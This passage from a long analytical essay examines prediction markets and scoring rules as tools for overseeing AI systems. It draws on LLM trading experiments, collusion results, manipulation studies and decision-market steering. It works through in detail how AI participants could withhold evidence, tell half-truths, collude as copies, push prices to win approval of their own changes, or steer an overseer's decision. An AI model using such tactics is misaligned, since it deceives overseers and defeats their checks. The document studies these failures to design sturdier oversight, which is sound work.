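| Easy | almost 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | almost 1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 0.5 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard puzzle, only 10.4% of the April markets closed more than 0.9 away from the truth, compared with 30.3% of all the January markets. But 66% of the April markets closed near 0.5. A price near 0.5 would not mislead an overseer, but the overseer would have paid for a market without learning anything from it.

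The traders' signals were complementary in these puzzles, so in theory the traders had reasons to delay and bluff. They did conceal information in their messages. In the markets that allowed public comments, traders' private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments averaged 40. Galanis treats the gap as a measure of hoarding, but it is a weak one, because a private explanation can be longer without containing any secret. He also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment disclosed, withheld or misstated the trader's signal. Concealment was greatest in the first round.

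The timing of the disclosures suggests that the traders were not following a plan. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when they knew that the market would run for nine rounds. The first and second traders did not become more open at their own last trade, when honesty could no longer reduce their profits. On average, the first two traders lost money and only the third made any, although all three would have profited on average by trading honestly and reasoning correctly. The wrong prices thus seem to come more from poor reasoning than from successful manipulation. The experiment gives little evidence of what would happen if traders could carry out Alice's bluff.

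### Selling evidence to a judge

*AI safety via market making* traces the idea of paying a participant for changing a judge's mind to Katja Grace, an AI researcher, who earlier proposed a scheme called "How to buy a truth from a liar". The buyer pays the liar whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that the scheme would not work, because a liar who plans ahead would earn the most by splitting its information into arbitrarily small pieces.

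Splitting does not always pay. If all the evidence points the same way, moving a judge from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4 in total whether the liar does it in one step or in forty. The extra money comes from moving the judge back and forth. Suppose the judge starts at 0.5 and the liar knows the answer. Revealing it outright moves the judge to 0 or 1 and earns 0.5. Suppose the liar instead releases weak evidence, each piece of which moves the judge up or down by a small amount δ, with both directions equally likely from the judge's point of view. The judge's probability then follows a random walk, which takes 0.25/δ² steps on average to reach 0 or 1. At a payment of δ per step, the liar expects

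$$\frac{0.25}{\delta^2}\times\delta=\frac{0.25}{\delta}.$$

With steps of 0.05 this comes to 5, ten times the payment for telling the truth at once. With steps of 0.01 it comes to 25, and there is no upper limit. The judge makes no mistakes and ends up with the right answer. The scheme fails because it pays for every movement, including those that cancel out. An LMSR charges a trader for moving the price away from the truth, so going back and forth earns nothing.

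Shah's coin example shows the same problem. Each revealed coin shifts the judge's estimate by half a head, so a participant who reveals 100 coins one at a time earns about 50 in total. Revealing all 100 in a single message would earn only about 4 on average, because most of the heads and tails cancel.

A participant may also leave out evidence. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, one fact raises the judge's estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, and a second lowers it to 0.2. If the judge pays at once, according to its own new belief, a participant earns 0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31 for revealing only the first fact, but only 0.04 for revealing both. If the bet settled on the event itself, a participant that knew both facts would put the probability at 0.2 and would expect to lose 0.05 by moving the estimate to 0.4.

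A suspicious judge could sometimes work out what the participant left out. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's full example, the second piece of evidence could have come out the other way and raised the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5. A participant with that result would have reported it, because doing so would have earned the participant 0.51. Silence therefore suggests the unfavourable result, and a judge who noticed this would set the estimate at 0.2. But the judge has to know that the second piece of evidence exists and that the participant has seen it. An overseer that consults a much better-informed system will often know neither.

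### What myopia fixes

A participant that waits, bluffs or splits evidence gives up some payment now for a larger one later, so a myopic participant would not do any of these on purpose. In the example with the two modules, it would immediately move the price to match its own belief, whatever Bob might do next.

Myopia does not help with Kyle's insider, who trades only once and still reveals only half of what it knows. It holds back because the pricing rule sets one price for the whole order, and the remedies are a different pricing rule or a rival with the same information. Myopia also does not help with the half-truth, which earns the most immediately. Under Hubinger's payment rule, the first fact moves the prediction by 0.3, while both facts together move it by only 0.1. A myopic trader therefore reveals the misleading fact first and adds the other only if there is another round, in which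 the correction earns 0.2. A trader that planned ahead would do the same.

A myopic participant, which ignores later payments, also has no reason to spend one step collecting evidence that it can trade on only in the next. The overseer would have to reward the investigation separately or treat the investigation and the trade as a single step.

It is also unclear how to make a participant myopic. Galanis told some traders to maximise their payoff in the current round only, and others to maximise it over all rounds. The instruction had no significant effect on accuracy and little effect on what the traders disclosed. But these models seemed unable to plan across rounds, so the result does not show whether such an instruction would restrain a model that can plan ahead.

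Rewarding the trader for each round separately may not be enough either. Shah pointed out that a trader in the coin example could reveal a random coin in some rounds and nothing in others, and would then expect a positive reward in every round. Only the stricter myopia that Hubinger had in mind, in which the trader takes the market maker's predictions as given, rules this out.

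## Whether a group can profit by misreporting together

Participants who each do best by telling the truth when acting alone may do better by misreporting together, even if they all care only about the payments. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, studied an overseer that pays each participant separately by a strictly proper scoring rule. They proved that on a yes/no question, any group whose members disagree has a collusion arbitrage, a joint misreport that raises the group's total payment whatever the outcome.

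### A sure profit from disagreement

Suppose an overseer pays each of three participants 1 minus its squared error. They believe that the probability of yes is 40%, 50% and 90%. The average is 60%, and they agree that all three will report that. Their squared errors are:

| Belief | If yes, honest report | If yes, report of 60% | If no, honest report | If no, report of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
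| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

The group loses 0.14 less in total either way. To see why the saving is the same, write x for the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), p_i for the n beliefs and p̄ for their average. Then

$$\sum_i (x-p_i)^2 = n(x-\bar p)^2+\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

Reporting the average removes the last term, which does not depend on x. The gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so two participants at 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as two at 40% and 60%. Copies of a model that all hold the same belief gain nothing. An overseer that follows Drexler's advice to recruit varied participants therefore makes this kind of collusion more profitable, though perhaps also harder to arrange.

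A group can profit by agreeing on a single report under every strictly proper rule. Each report earns one payment if the answer is yes and another if it is no. The group chooses a report q for which the difference between these two payments equals the average difference for the members' honest reports. If every member reports q, the group's total payment changes by the same amount whichever answer is correct. That amount is positive because someone who believed q would expect strictly more from reporting q than from any other report. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, the three participants would all report 64.5% and gain 39.9.

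They also have to share the gain. If the answer is yes, the participant that believed 90% earns 0.15 less than it would have by reporting honestly, so the others have to compensate it. One possible agreement gives each member what its honest report would have earned, plus a third of the 0.14 gain. Separate owners need a way to enforce such an agreement, while a company that owns all three participants doesn't need one. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) notes a common worry that smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed payments automatically, provide that enforcement.

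The forecasters may not know they are colluding. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts and submits the same combined report for everyone. It pays each person what their own forecast would have earned and keeps the difference. The portal doesn't need to know anything about the question. A service that sends an overseer's questions to several AI models could do the same.

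The overseer loses money because it pays more for reports that contain less information. It also can't see how much the participants disagree. Three reports of 60% look like a consensus, even though one participant was nearly sure. Nor can the overseer build up track records, because the participant who was right about this question filed the same report as the two who were less accurate. Chun and Shachter point out one exception. If the overseer uses the squared-error rule and looks only at the average, collusion costs it money but does not distort its information.

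An overseer might try to avoid the extra cost by making participants pay one another. In one such scheme, each participant receives its own score minus the average score of all participants. The payments add up to zero, but a coalition of only some participants can still profit at the others' expense. If our three participants belong to a group of six with equal stakes, they keep half of the 0.14, and the other three lose that amount. Chun and Shachter found that in a large group, a coalition earns the most when it controls half of the stakes.

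A guarantee of "no arbitrage" may cover only participants acting alone. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) presents a betting scheme for language models in which each model does best by predicting truthfully, whatever the others do. One version also guarantees no arbitrage, meaning that no single model can lock in a profit, but this does not rule out a joint profit for several models.

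### Why a single market does better

A logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) pays traders for changes to one shared price, so when all the traders collude, their combined payment depends only on that price's opening and closing values. Raising the closing price of yes increases the payment if the answer is yes and reduces it if the answer is no. No closing price can therefore pay more than another in both cases, which rules out collusion arbitrage.

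A coalition that has no stake outside the market and pools its evidence does best by setting the final price at its shared belief, as a single forecaster would. If its members still disagree, they may compromise on a price, but every member would expect to lose from a price outside the range of their beliefs.

Collusion may help the overseer here. In the previous section's example with two software modules, Alice gained by letting Bob trade first. As a coalition they expect 56.2 whoever trades first, so they have no reason to delay or bluff. A coalition also has no reason to run the same test ten times. In Kyle's market, by contrast, insiders who form a cartel go back to revealing only half of what they know.

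The single price also prevents the overseer from paying twice for the same information. Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, gives an example in which two participants have the same evidence and a third has different evidence. Each participant's evidence alone would justify a probability of 0.7, and all the evidence together justifies 0.9. Suppose the question opens at 0.5, b is 100 and the event happens. Paying each participant separately for improving on the opening estimate would cost 100.9. The market pays 58.8 in total, and its closing price reflects all the evidence.

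### Outsiders, deadlines and judges

These results depend on the coalition including everyone who trades. If some traders are outside the coalition, its profit is the overseer's total payout minus what the outsiders earn. A coalition that trades last still wants to leave the price at its real belief, but before that it can gain by causing outsiders to lose money.

Conitzer gives an example of how cheaply a trader can do this. One trader knows x and another knows y, each of which is 0 or 1, and the question is whether they match. x is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while y is 1 with probability 0.51. If the first trader sees x = 1, it should raise the price slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51. If it lowers the price to 0.49 instead, it expects to lose only 0.06 at b = 100. If the second trader is a trusting outsider and sees y = 1, it concludes that x is 0 and drives the price down to, say, 0.01. The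 values do match, so correcting the price to 0.99 earns 460.

A lone trader would need a second trade to profit from misreporting, but in a coalition one member can misreport and another can collect the profit. Limiting each participant to one trade therefore does not stop a group. The outsider still has to trust the first move, and would stop well short of 0.01 if it suspected a trick.

Outsiders who ignore the price can lose too. Chun and Shachter showed that collusion arbitrage becomes possible again under a market scoring rule if an outsider trades just before each coalition member and the outsiders' reports do not depend on what the members do. Each member is then paid its own score minus a fixed amount, as if the overseer had paid it separately. If an outsider also makes the last trade, collusion does not change the overseer's total payment, and the outsiders bear the whole cost. Chun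 and Shachter call these conditions "rather strong", but the conditions would hold for simple AI traders that submit their own estimates without looking at the current price.

The guarantee for a coalition of all traders also covers only the closing price. Intermediate prices cancel out of the coalition's total profit, so it can leave the price wrong all week and lose nothing if it corrects it in the last minute. If the market closes on Friday, an overseer that needs an answer on Wednesday has no assurance that the price is right. The overseer could close the market at a random time. With b = 100 and a belief of 0.8, a coalition that leaves the price at 0.5 forgoes an expected profit of 19.3 if the market closes at that price, so a 10% risk of closing costs it about 1.9. A known deadline also helps a coalition that has misled outsiders, because whoever trades last collects the profit from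 correcting the price.

Payments based on a judge's verdict remove the protection altogether. Suppose yes opens at 0.2 in an LMSR with b = 100, and a coalition of all the participants can convince the judge of either answer. If the coalition moves the price close to 1 and the judge says yes, it earns 160.9. If it moves the price close to 0 and the judge says no, it earns 22.3. It therefore earns about seven times as much by persuading the judge of the surprising answer, whether or not that answer is true, and nobody in the market has a reason to object.

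### Payment rules that remove the sure profit

Some overseers need separate reports, for instance to compare participants or to prevent them from copying the current price. Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule for several participants could avoid collusion arbitrage. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found one that does so as long as nobody reports a probability too close to 0 or 1. If S is the sum of all n reports, participant i receives

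$$\left(S-\frac n2\right)^k+k\,(x-p_i)\left(S-\frac n2\right)^{k-1},$$

where k is an even number. If all reports lie between ε and 1 − ε, the rule is safe from collusion arbitrage whenever k is greater than (n + 2)/(2ε). A coalition's total payment then depends only on the sum of its reports. A higher sum pays more if the answer is yes and less if it is no, so no change pays more in both cases.

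However, the payments vary too widely to be practical. With five participants and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k has to be at least 36. If the answer is yes, each participant then receives about 190 billion units when everyone reports 0.9, but less than a billionth of a unit when everyone reports 0.6. The overseer can divide all the payments by a large constant, but then participants have practically no incentive to be accurate about questions near 50%.

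Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, removed the restriction on reports. For a yes/no question, write p_i for the probability that participant i gave to the outcome that occurred, and p̄₋ᵢ for the average that the others gave it. The payment is

$$s(p_i)-(n-1)^2\,s(\bar p_{-i})+\alpha\,\bar p_{-i},\qquad s(p)=-2(1-p)^2,$$

where α is a constant that is either negative or at least 4(n − 1)². Participants earn more for being accurate and less when the others are accurate on average. They can't affect the others' reports by acting alone, so honesty is still their best choice. When the participants at 40%, 50% and 90% all switch to 60%, their own scores improve by 0.28 in total. But the averages also become more accurate, which costs them exactly 0.28.

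This rule protects against a guaranteed profit from misreporting, but a coalition may settle for an expected one. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, says that a rule admits "expected arbitrage" if there is a joint misreport that every member expects to raise the group's total. The 2021 rule admits it. If all the participants are certain that the answer is yes, and α is just below zero, they expect almost nothing for saying so. If there are three participants and they all report that yes is impossible, each expects 6. The lie is not a collusion arbitrage, because it would leave them worse off than honesty if the answer were no, but they are certain that it is yes.

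A group can profit from misreporting even when its members aren't certain of the outcome. Three copies of a model that all believe 90% expect about 0.54 each for honest reports and 5.4 each for reporting 0%. Separate scoring rules are instead vulnerable to groups that disagree and safe against groups that agree, so an overseer that runs copies of one model would do better with them than with this repair. Freeman and colleagues' rule distorts reports of shared beliefs much less. With n = 5 and k = 36, five copies that all believe 70% do best by reporting about 73%.

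Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, tried to close this gap with two randomized schemes. In the first, the overseer collects all the reports, pairs the participants at random and pays each one its own quadratic score minus its partner's. In the second, it arranges them in a random ring and subtracts the previous participant's score instead. Edwards argues that colluders can't prepare for a random draw they haven't seen, and presents both schemes as free of expected arbitrage.

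Pairs and rings can still let a coalition profit on average when it includes only some of the participants. The proof for pairs considers whether a participant can gain while its partner's report stays fixed, and the proof for rings assumes that the coalition's members sit next to each other. If our three colluders are in a group of six, payments between two colluders cancel, and each colluder has a 3/5 chance of drawing an outsider. With the squared error from the first example, if all three report 60%, the coalition's total rises by 3/5 of 0.14, or 0.084, on average over the draw, whatever the answer. The ring has the same average. An unlucky draw can cost the colluders money, so the profit is no longer certain, but every member expects one.

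If everyone joins the coalition, their payments under either scheme always add up to zero. Edwards notes that participants who share a belief could then all report something else, but any one of them would gain by reporting the truth. This protects the overseer if each participant cares about its own payment. Copies that care about their total payment would have no reason to prefer the truth, whereas in an LMSR they would still earn the most by getting the closing price right.

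Overseers can also accept weaker incentives. Freeman and colleagues suggest paying everyone the score of the median report. A group can move the median only if at least one member reports on the wrong side of its own belief, and that member expects to lose by doing so. However, most participants can't affect their payment. In our example the median is 50%, and the participant that believes 90% earns the same for any report from 50% to 100%. Another option pays 1 to everyone who gives the true outcome a probability above 50%, so the overseer learns only which side each participant favours. Freeman and colleagues combine the two by adding a small payment based on the median report's score to this second rule. Honesty is then never worse than a lie and sometimes better, but participants may have little reason to spend effort on an accurate number.

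| Payment rule | Group whose members disagree | Group whose members share one belief |
|---|---|---|
| Separate proper scores | Certain gain | No gain |
| LMSR, all traders in the group | No certain gain | No gain |
| Freeman and colleagues, k large enough | No certain gain if reports stay within bounds | Small expected gain from exaggerating |
| Neyman and Roughgarden, α just below zero, three or more members | No certain gain | Can be a large expected gain from lying |
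| Edwards, only some participants in the group | Gain on average over the draw | No gain |
| Median score | No certain gain | No gain |

Side payments give a group more ways to profit by misreporting together. Neyman proved that a group with an expected arbitrage can always divide the proceeds so that no member expects to lose and at least one expects to gain. As the thesis defines the problem, no proper rule can withstand groups that redistribute their payments arbitrarily, because two members who disagree could report honestly and bet against each other on the side. Such a bet would not mislead the overseer, so a more useful definition would count only agreements that change what the members report. Side payments could change reports under the median rule, where the participant at 90% might pay the one at 50% to report a higher figure. None of these rules was designed for participants with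 an outside stake, which can outweigh any fixed payment for honesty.

### Open entry

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh rely on a different defence. Their marginal value mechanism does not fix the number of copies, so a new copy can always undo a deal among the existing ones.

The total reward adds up as it does in an LMSR, but the overseer calculates it from its own final beliefs, and the copies control the information it receives. In the half-truth example from the first section, a coalition receives 0.31 for revealing only the first fact and 0.04 for revealing both, so it withholds the second. A newcomer that maximizes only its own payment earns 0.09 by revealing the second fact, which reduces the first copy's payment from 0.31 to −0.05.

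The first copy could pay the newcomer to stay silent. It stands to lose 0.36, and each newcomer wants at least 0.09. These figures are rounded, and with the exact ones the first copy can afford to pay three newcomers but not a fourth. The real strength of open entry is therefore that a deal with the existing participants is no use if more can keep arriving.

But the newcomer in this mechanism is always another copy of the same model. If the copies care about their combined payment, no newcomer needs a bribe to stay quiet, because speaking up would earn it 0.09 but reduce the total by 0.27. This holds however many possible entrants there are.

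Developers can partly influence which of these cases occurs. If training rewards each message by its own payment, it reinforces the correction that earns 0.09 and discourages the half-truth that earns −0.05. If it rewards every copy for the group's total, it teaches the copies to leave half-truths uncorrected. Separate rewards don't guarantee separate goals, since copies may share an aim acquired elsewhere in training, but pooled rewards would directly undermine the defence.

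Open entry also does little to protect an overseer that pays each participant a separate score. An honest newcomer can't reduce the coalition's payments, because those payments don't depend on the newcomer's report. An owner can also enter extra copies and collect a payment for each, even though they all rely on the same evidence. An LMSR with honest newcomers is safer, since they can profit by correcting a wrong price before the market closes.

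The overseer could admit only newcomers from another developer. They would be less likely to share the coalition's interests, but they might not know the missing fact. A copy of a member would know it, which is why the marginal value mechanism uses copies. The overseer can give every newcomer the same information if the fact is in a file. But if finding the fact takes an ability that only one model has, the only newcomers able to expose the coalition are copies of its members.

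## What happens when a participant gains from the verdict itself

A participant has an outside stake if it gains from the price or verdict itself, apart from its trading profit. Politicians have sometimes bet on themselves to look more likely to win, as Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) note in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* An AI system might similarly gain if an overseer deploys it, approves its plan or believes its account of a failure. It may then accept trading losses to bring about that result.

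### What it costs to move the price

Suppose an overseer runs a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with b = 100 on whether a software change is safe. The real probability is 0.2, and so is the price. The system that wrote the change wants the price to be 0.8, so it buys 277 yes shares for 138.6. It gains 138.6 if the change is safe and loses 138.6 if it isn't, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 138.6 − 0.2 × 138.6 = 83.2. In general, moving the price from a real probability π to r has an expected cost of

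$$b\left[\pi\ln\frac{\pi}{r}+(1-\pi)\ln\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}\right].$$

| Price after the push | Expected cost at a real probability of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 19.3 |
| 0.8 | 83.2 |
| 0.95 | 190.6 |

An honest trader who knows the real probability can move the price back from 0.8 to 0.2 and expect to earn the same 83.2 at the manipulator's expense. The manipulator can push again, but each push ties up another 138.6. With 1,000 to spend, it can push seven times, and the honest trader needs about as much money to reverse all seven. The honest trader also needs time to respond before the market closes.

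If nobody corrects the price, the overseer's only protection is what it costs the system to push the price up. If the overseer approves the change at a price of 0.8, the system has a reason to manipulate the market whenever approval is worth more than 83.2 to it. To deter this, b must be at least 1.2 times the value of approval to the system. For an approval worth 1,000,000, b would have to be about 1,200,000, and an overseer that opened the market at 0.5 could lose up to 833,000.

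Even this protects the overseer only against large lies. If the real probability is 0.75, pushing the price to 0.8 costs just 0.7 at b = 100. The overseer could replace the cutoff with a probability of approval equal to the closing price. A system that values approval at S would then gain S times any increase in the price, and it would do best by choosing the r that satisfies

$$r-\pi=\frac{S}{b}\,r(1-r).$$

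Some distortion is always profitable, because a very small push costs almost nothing. With b equal to the stake, the system moves the price from 0.2 to 0.45. With b at ten times the stake, it moves the price only to 0.217, but the overseer could lose almost seven times the stake. These figures assume that the system cannot influence how the overseer settles the bet.

No value of b deters a participant that doesn't care about trading losses. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, study such a manipulator in a market with a single round of trading. It pretends to have one of the most favourable pieces of evidence, chosen at random. They propose limiting how far a trade can move the price. This reduces the damage one manipulator can do, but it also restricts an honest trader with strong evidence. A manipulator that can enter many copies of itself could also get around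 the limit.

### How a manipulator can help

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. They start with a version of Kyle's market, in which noise traders hide the insider's orders, and add a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and can allow for it, so the average doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading acts as noise. Informed traders profit from noise, so more participants find it worthwhile to become informed.

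In the earlier example of a software migration, a lone insider earned 100 on average, and two insiders earned 47 each. If working out the answer costs 60, only one participant will do it, and the price will reveal half of the information. If an unpredictable manipulator doubles the noise, the insiders' profits also double. Two insiders would then earn 94 each and three would earn 58 each, so two participants will do the work, and the price will reveal 67% of the information.

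The argument holds only if other participants know that someone may be manipulating the price, can find out the truth, and have the money to trade on it. Hanson's essay *Rah Price Manipulators* likewise assumes that almost anyone can trade and that people know that someone wants to manipulate the price. An oversight market may not meet these conditions, for instance if only copies of the manipulator can do the analysis.

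### Whether others can tell an honest trade from a bluff

When only one participant has the evidence, the others have to judge that participant by its trades. Chen, Gao and colleagues model this in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (2011), using two traders in an LMSR market. Alice trades first and gains outside the market from a higher closing price. Bob trades second, has no outside stake, and knows about Alice's.

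Suppose Alice's evidence puts the probability that a change is safe at either 0.8 or 0.2, Bob has no evidence, and b is 100. Alice's gain outside the market rises in proportion to the closing price and is 100 higher at 0.8 than at 0.2. If Bob believed whatever she reported, Alice would report 0.8 even when her evidence supported 0.2, losing 83.2 in the market to gain 100 outside it. Bob therefore can't assume that a report of 0.8 matches her evidence.

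However, if Alice has good evidence, she can prove it by exaggerating. If she moves the price to 0.84, she expects to lose only 0.6 compared with reporting 0.8. With bad evidence, the same report would cost her 100, cancelling out what she could gain from it. Bob can therefore conclude that her evidence is good, and he brings the price back to 0.8. Chen and colleagues call this a separating equilibrium, because Alice's report differs according to her evidence, so Bob can always tell which evidence she has. They compare it to Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers find education easier than others do and so can use it to show employers their ability.

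The proof costs more as the stake grows. With a stake of 1,000 in this example, Alice has to move the price to within two millionths of 1, at an expected cost of about 212. An overseer that reads the price before Bob trades would also see an exaggerated figure.

A separating equilibrium exists exactly when Alice would be willing to move the price at least as high with good evidence as with bad evidence. This condition always holds if Alice's evidence and Bob's are independent. It can fail if they are related, because Alice may then expect to gain much more from persuading Bob when her evidence is bad. Even when a separating equilibrium exists, there may also be pooling equilibria, in which Alice sometimes makes the same report with good and bad evidence, and in the extreme case Bob learns nothing from her report.

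The result also depends on Bob knowing that Alice has a stake. Suppose only one participant in ten has one, and good and bad evidence are equally common. A participant with good evidence and no stake has no reason to exaggerate, so it reports 0.8. In one equilibrium, everyone with good evidence reports 0.8, as does everyone with bad evidence and a stake. Bob then sets the price at 0.745, the average probability for those who report 0.8. The participants bluffing with bad evidence gain 91 outside the market and lose 83.2 in it, so they keep bluffing. Chen and colleagues proved that no equilibrium can fully separate good evidence from bad whenever the possible stake is large enough to make such a bluff worthwhile, however unlikely it is that a participant has one.

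Uncertainty about the manipulator can therefore help in Hanson and Oprea's model, where other traders can investigate the question themselves. In the model with Alice and Bob, it destroys trust because Bob cannot check Alice's evidence. An overseer that consults a better-informed AI system is often in Bob's position and may not know the system's goals.

### Manipulation in the laboratory

In laboratory markets, manipulators with limited incentives mostly failed. In an experiment published in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid half of the traders extra for higher prices. The other traders knew the manipulators would push prices up and accepted lower prices to compensate, so the market remained accurate.

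In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could see the prices but not trade. Some traders received a bonus for misleading these observers. They tried, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. The manipulators in both experiments bore their own trading losses but shared the benefits of manipulation, so each had a reason to leave the costly trades to the others.

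*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed these restraints. In its basic market, eight people traded a contract worth 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes. In another version, a manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 rounds. The manipulator knew the true value, had plenty of money, and was paid more when the forecasters put money on the wrong outcome, regardless of trading profits or losses.

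These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to combine information and misled the forecasters. Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulators and ran only one session of each version, so the result shows that manipulation can succeed, but not how often. The outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative even when the completed trades were not. An overseer using an LMSR would not have this information, because traders deal directly with the market maker and leave no such offers.

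### Manipulation outside the laboratory

Rasooly and Rozzi tested manipulation in 817 yes/no markets on Manifold, a website where people trade with a play currency that, at the time, they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly raised each market's price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. Their trades contained no information, so other traders had good reason to reverse them. The average gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and was still 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

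The price recovered faster where traders had other information to rely on. When a question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, 47% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23% for other questions, although this difference was only weakly significant. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% disappeared. One possible reason the effect lasted, according to Rasooly and Rozzi's model, is that traders partly adopt the market price as their own belief. In a simulation where they adopted it completely, the price never recovered.

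Traders also have little reason to correct small errors. In an LMSR with b = 100, moving the price from 0.55 back to a true probability of 0.5 earns an expected profit of only 0.5. Manifold uses a different pricing formula, but Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, so traders could earn little by correcting prices. Automated traders were already common on the site, but they were not enough to remove the errors.

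In a follow-up with real money, Rasooly and Rozzi found a similar pattern. They moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. The price gap shrank but remained visible throughout the six days for which they had complete data. Each trade cost $15.72 on average. They did not test large pushes, which might look more suspicious and would be more profitable to correct.

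Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, instead simulated a market with 100 well-informed bettors and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others. The whale valued the contract at 0.6, about 0.1 above its expected true value. It needed around 40% of all the money in the market to cause an error that the researchers considered meaningful. Well-informed bettors profited from the distortion, which is consistent with Hanson and Oprea's argument.

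The 40% figure is not a general safety threshold. Smart and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for the stable price,

$$m=(1-\rho)\,\eta+\rho W,$$

where η is the true value, W is the whale's valuation and ρ is its share of the money. With a 40% share and a valuation 0.1 too high, the whale shifts the price by 0.04. If the truth is 0.2 and the whale trades as if it were 0.8, the same share shifts the price by 0.24, to 0.44. An overseer that hands out trading budgets can limit each participant's share, but it has to count all copies with a common goal as one participant.

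The simulation also gave each ordinary bettor an independent view of the truth, so bettors that are copies of one model and make the same mistakes would provide less protection. Moderate herding, in which bettors give some weight to the market price, did not slow the recovery much. When bettors relied entirely on the price, errors faded more slowly and the price oscillated.

Experiments with AI traders have tested only parts of this problem. Galanis tested manipulation by starting markets at prices of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and found no average effect on accuracy, although the starting price mattered in the hardest puzzle. A trader that keeps pushing the price is a harder test. In Begin and colleagues' markets, adversarial Llama 3.1 8B traders declined about 45% of trades when they followed a rule to skip expensive ones, but that rule would only restrain an adversary that cares about the cost.

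### When the price decides what happens

A participant with no outside stake can also gain from influencing a decision, because the decision may determine how well the participant's forecasts score. This happens in decision markets, where participants predict what would happen under each option and the overseer then picks the option that looks best. The overseer can observe the result only for the option it picks, so it has to cancel the bets on the others, and a participant who made a false claim about a rejected option is not penalized.

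Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI forecaster to decide which patients get extra care. Suppose a type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The hospital scores the forecaster by a logarithmic rule with b = 100, using only what happens under the option it chooses. The expected score for an honest forecast is −32.5 if the patient gets no extra care and −50.0 if the patient does, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of death is 90% than when it is 20%. The forecaster therefore gains 17.5 in expected score by falsely claiming that extra care would raise the chance of death to 95%. The hospital then withholds the care, so it never finds out that the claim was false.

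Other scoring rules have the same weakness. Strictly proper rules give honest forecasters higher expected scores for more predictable outcomes, so forecasters gain by steering the overseer towards predictable options. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the overseer always takes the option that looks best, no rule that treats all outcomes alike can keep a single forecaster honest. An overseer could instead pay more for outcomes it likes, but it would then have to specify in advance how much it values each one.

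Another solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to increase the payment for unlikely ones. If the overseer picks an option 1% of the time, it multiplies the score for that option by 100, so lying about it loses a forecaster as much on average as lying about the favourite. But the overseer must then actually choose that option 1% of the time, even if that means deploying a system that every forecaster considers dangerous. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) uses this kind of scoring for participants who also care about the decision, and limits the harm they can do. Its guarantee assumes that the last trader knows the expected effects of each option given all available information.

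### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each for being more accurate than the others. If the overseer chooses option a, forecaster i receives

$$S_i=s(p_{i,a})-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_{j,a}),$$

where n is the number of forecasters, p_{i,a} is forecaster i's prediction for that option, and s is an ordinary strictly proper score. The payments always add up to zero. Two honest forecasters expect to earn nothing whichever option the overseer chooses, so neither gains by steering it towards the predictable one.

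In the hospital example, if both forecasters claim that extra care leads to death 95% of the time, the hospital withholds the care and both forecasters earn zero. If one instead reports the true rate of 20%, and the hospital acts on the most favourable prediction for each option, the patient gets the extra care. The honest forecaster then expects to earn 190.6, and the other expects to lose the same amount. A forecaster that exaggerates the benefits of a bad option also loses money to an honest rival if the overseer picks that option.

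Hudson proved that, when all forecasters know the same true probabilities, the overseer picks its best option in every equilibrium. Forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about the chosen option, but may still be wrong about the others. Hudson also tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Competitive training prevented the networks from learning to steer the decision and reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. How well this works for large AI systems with different information is still unknown.

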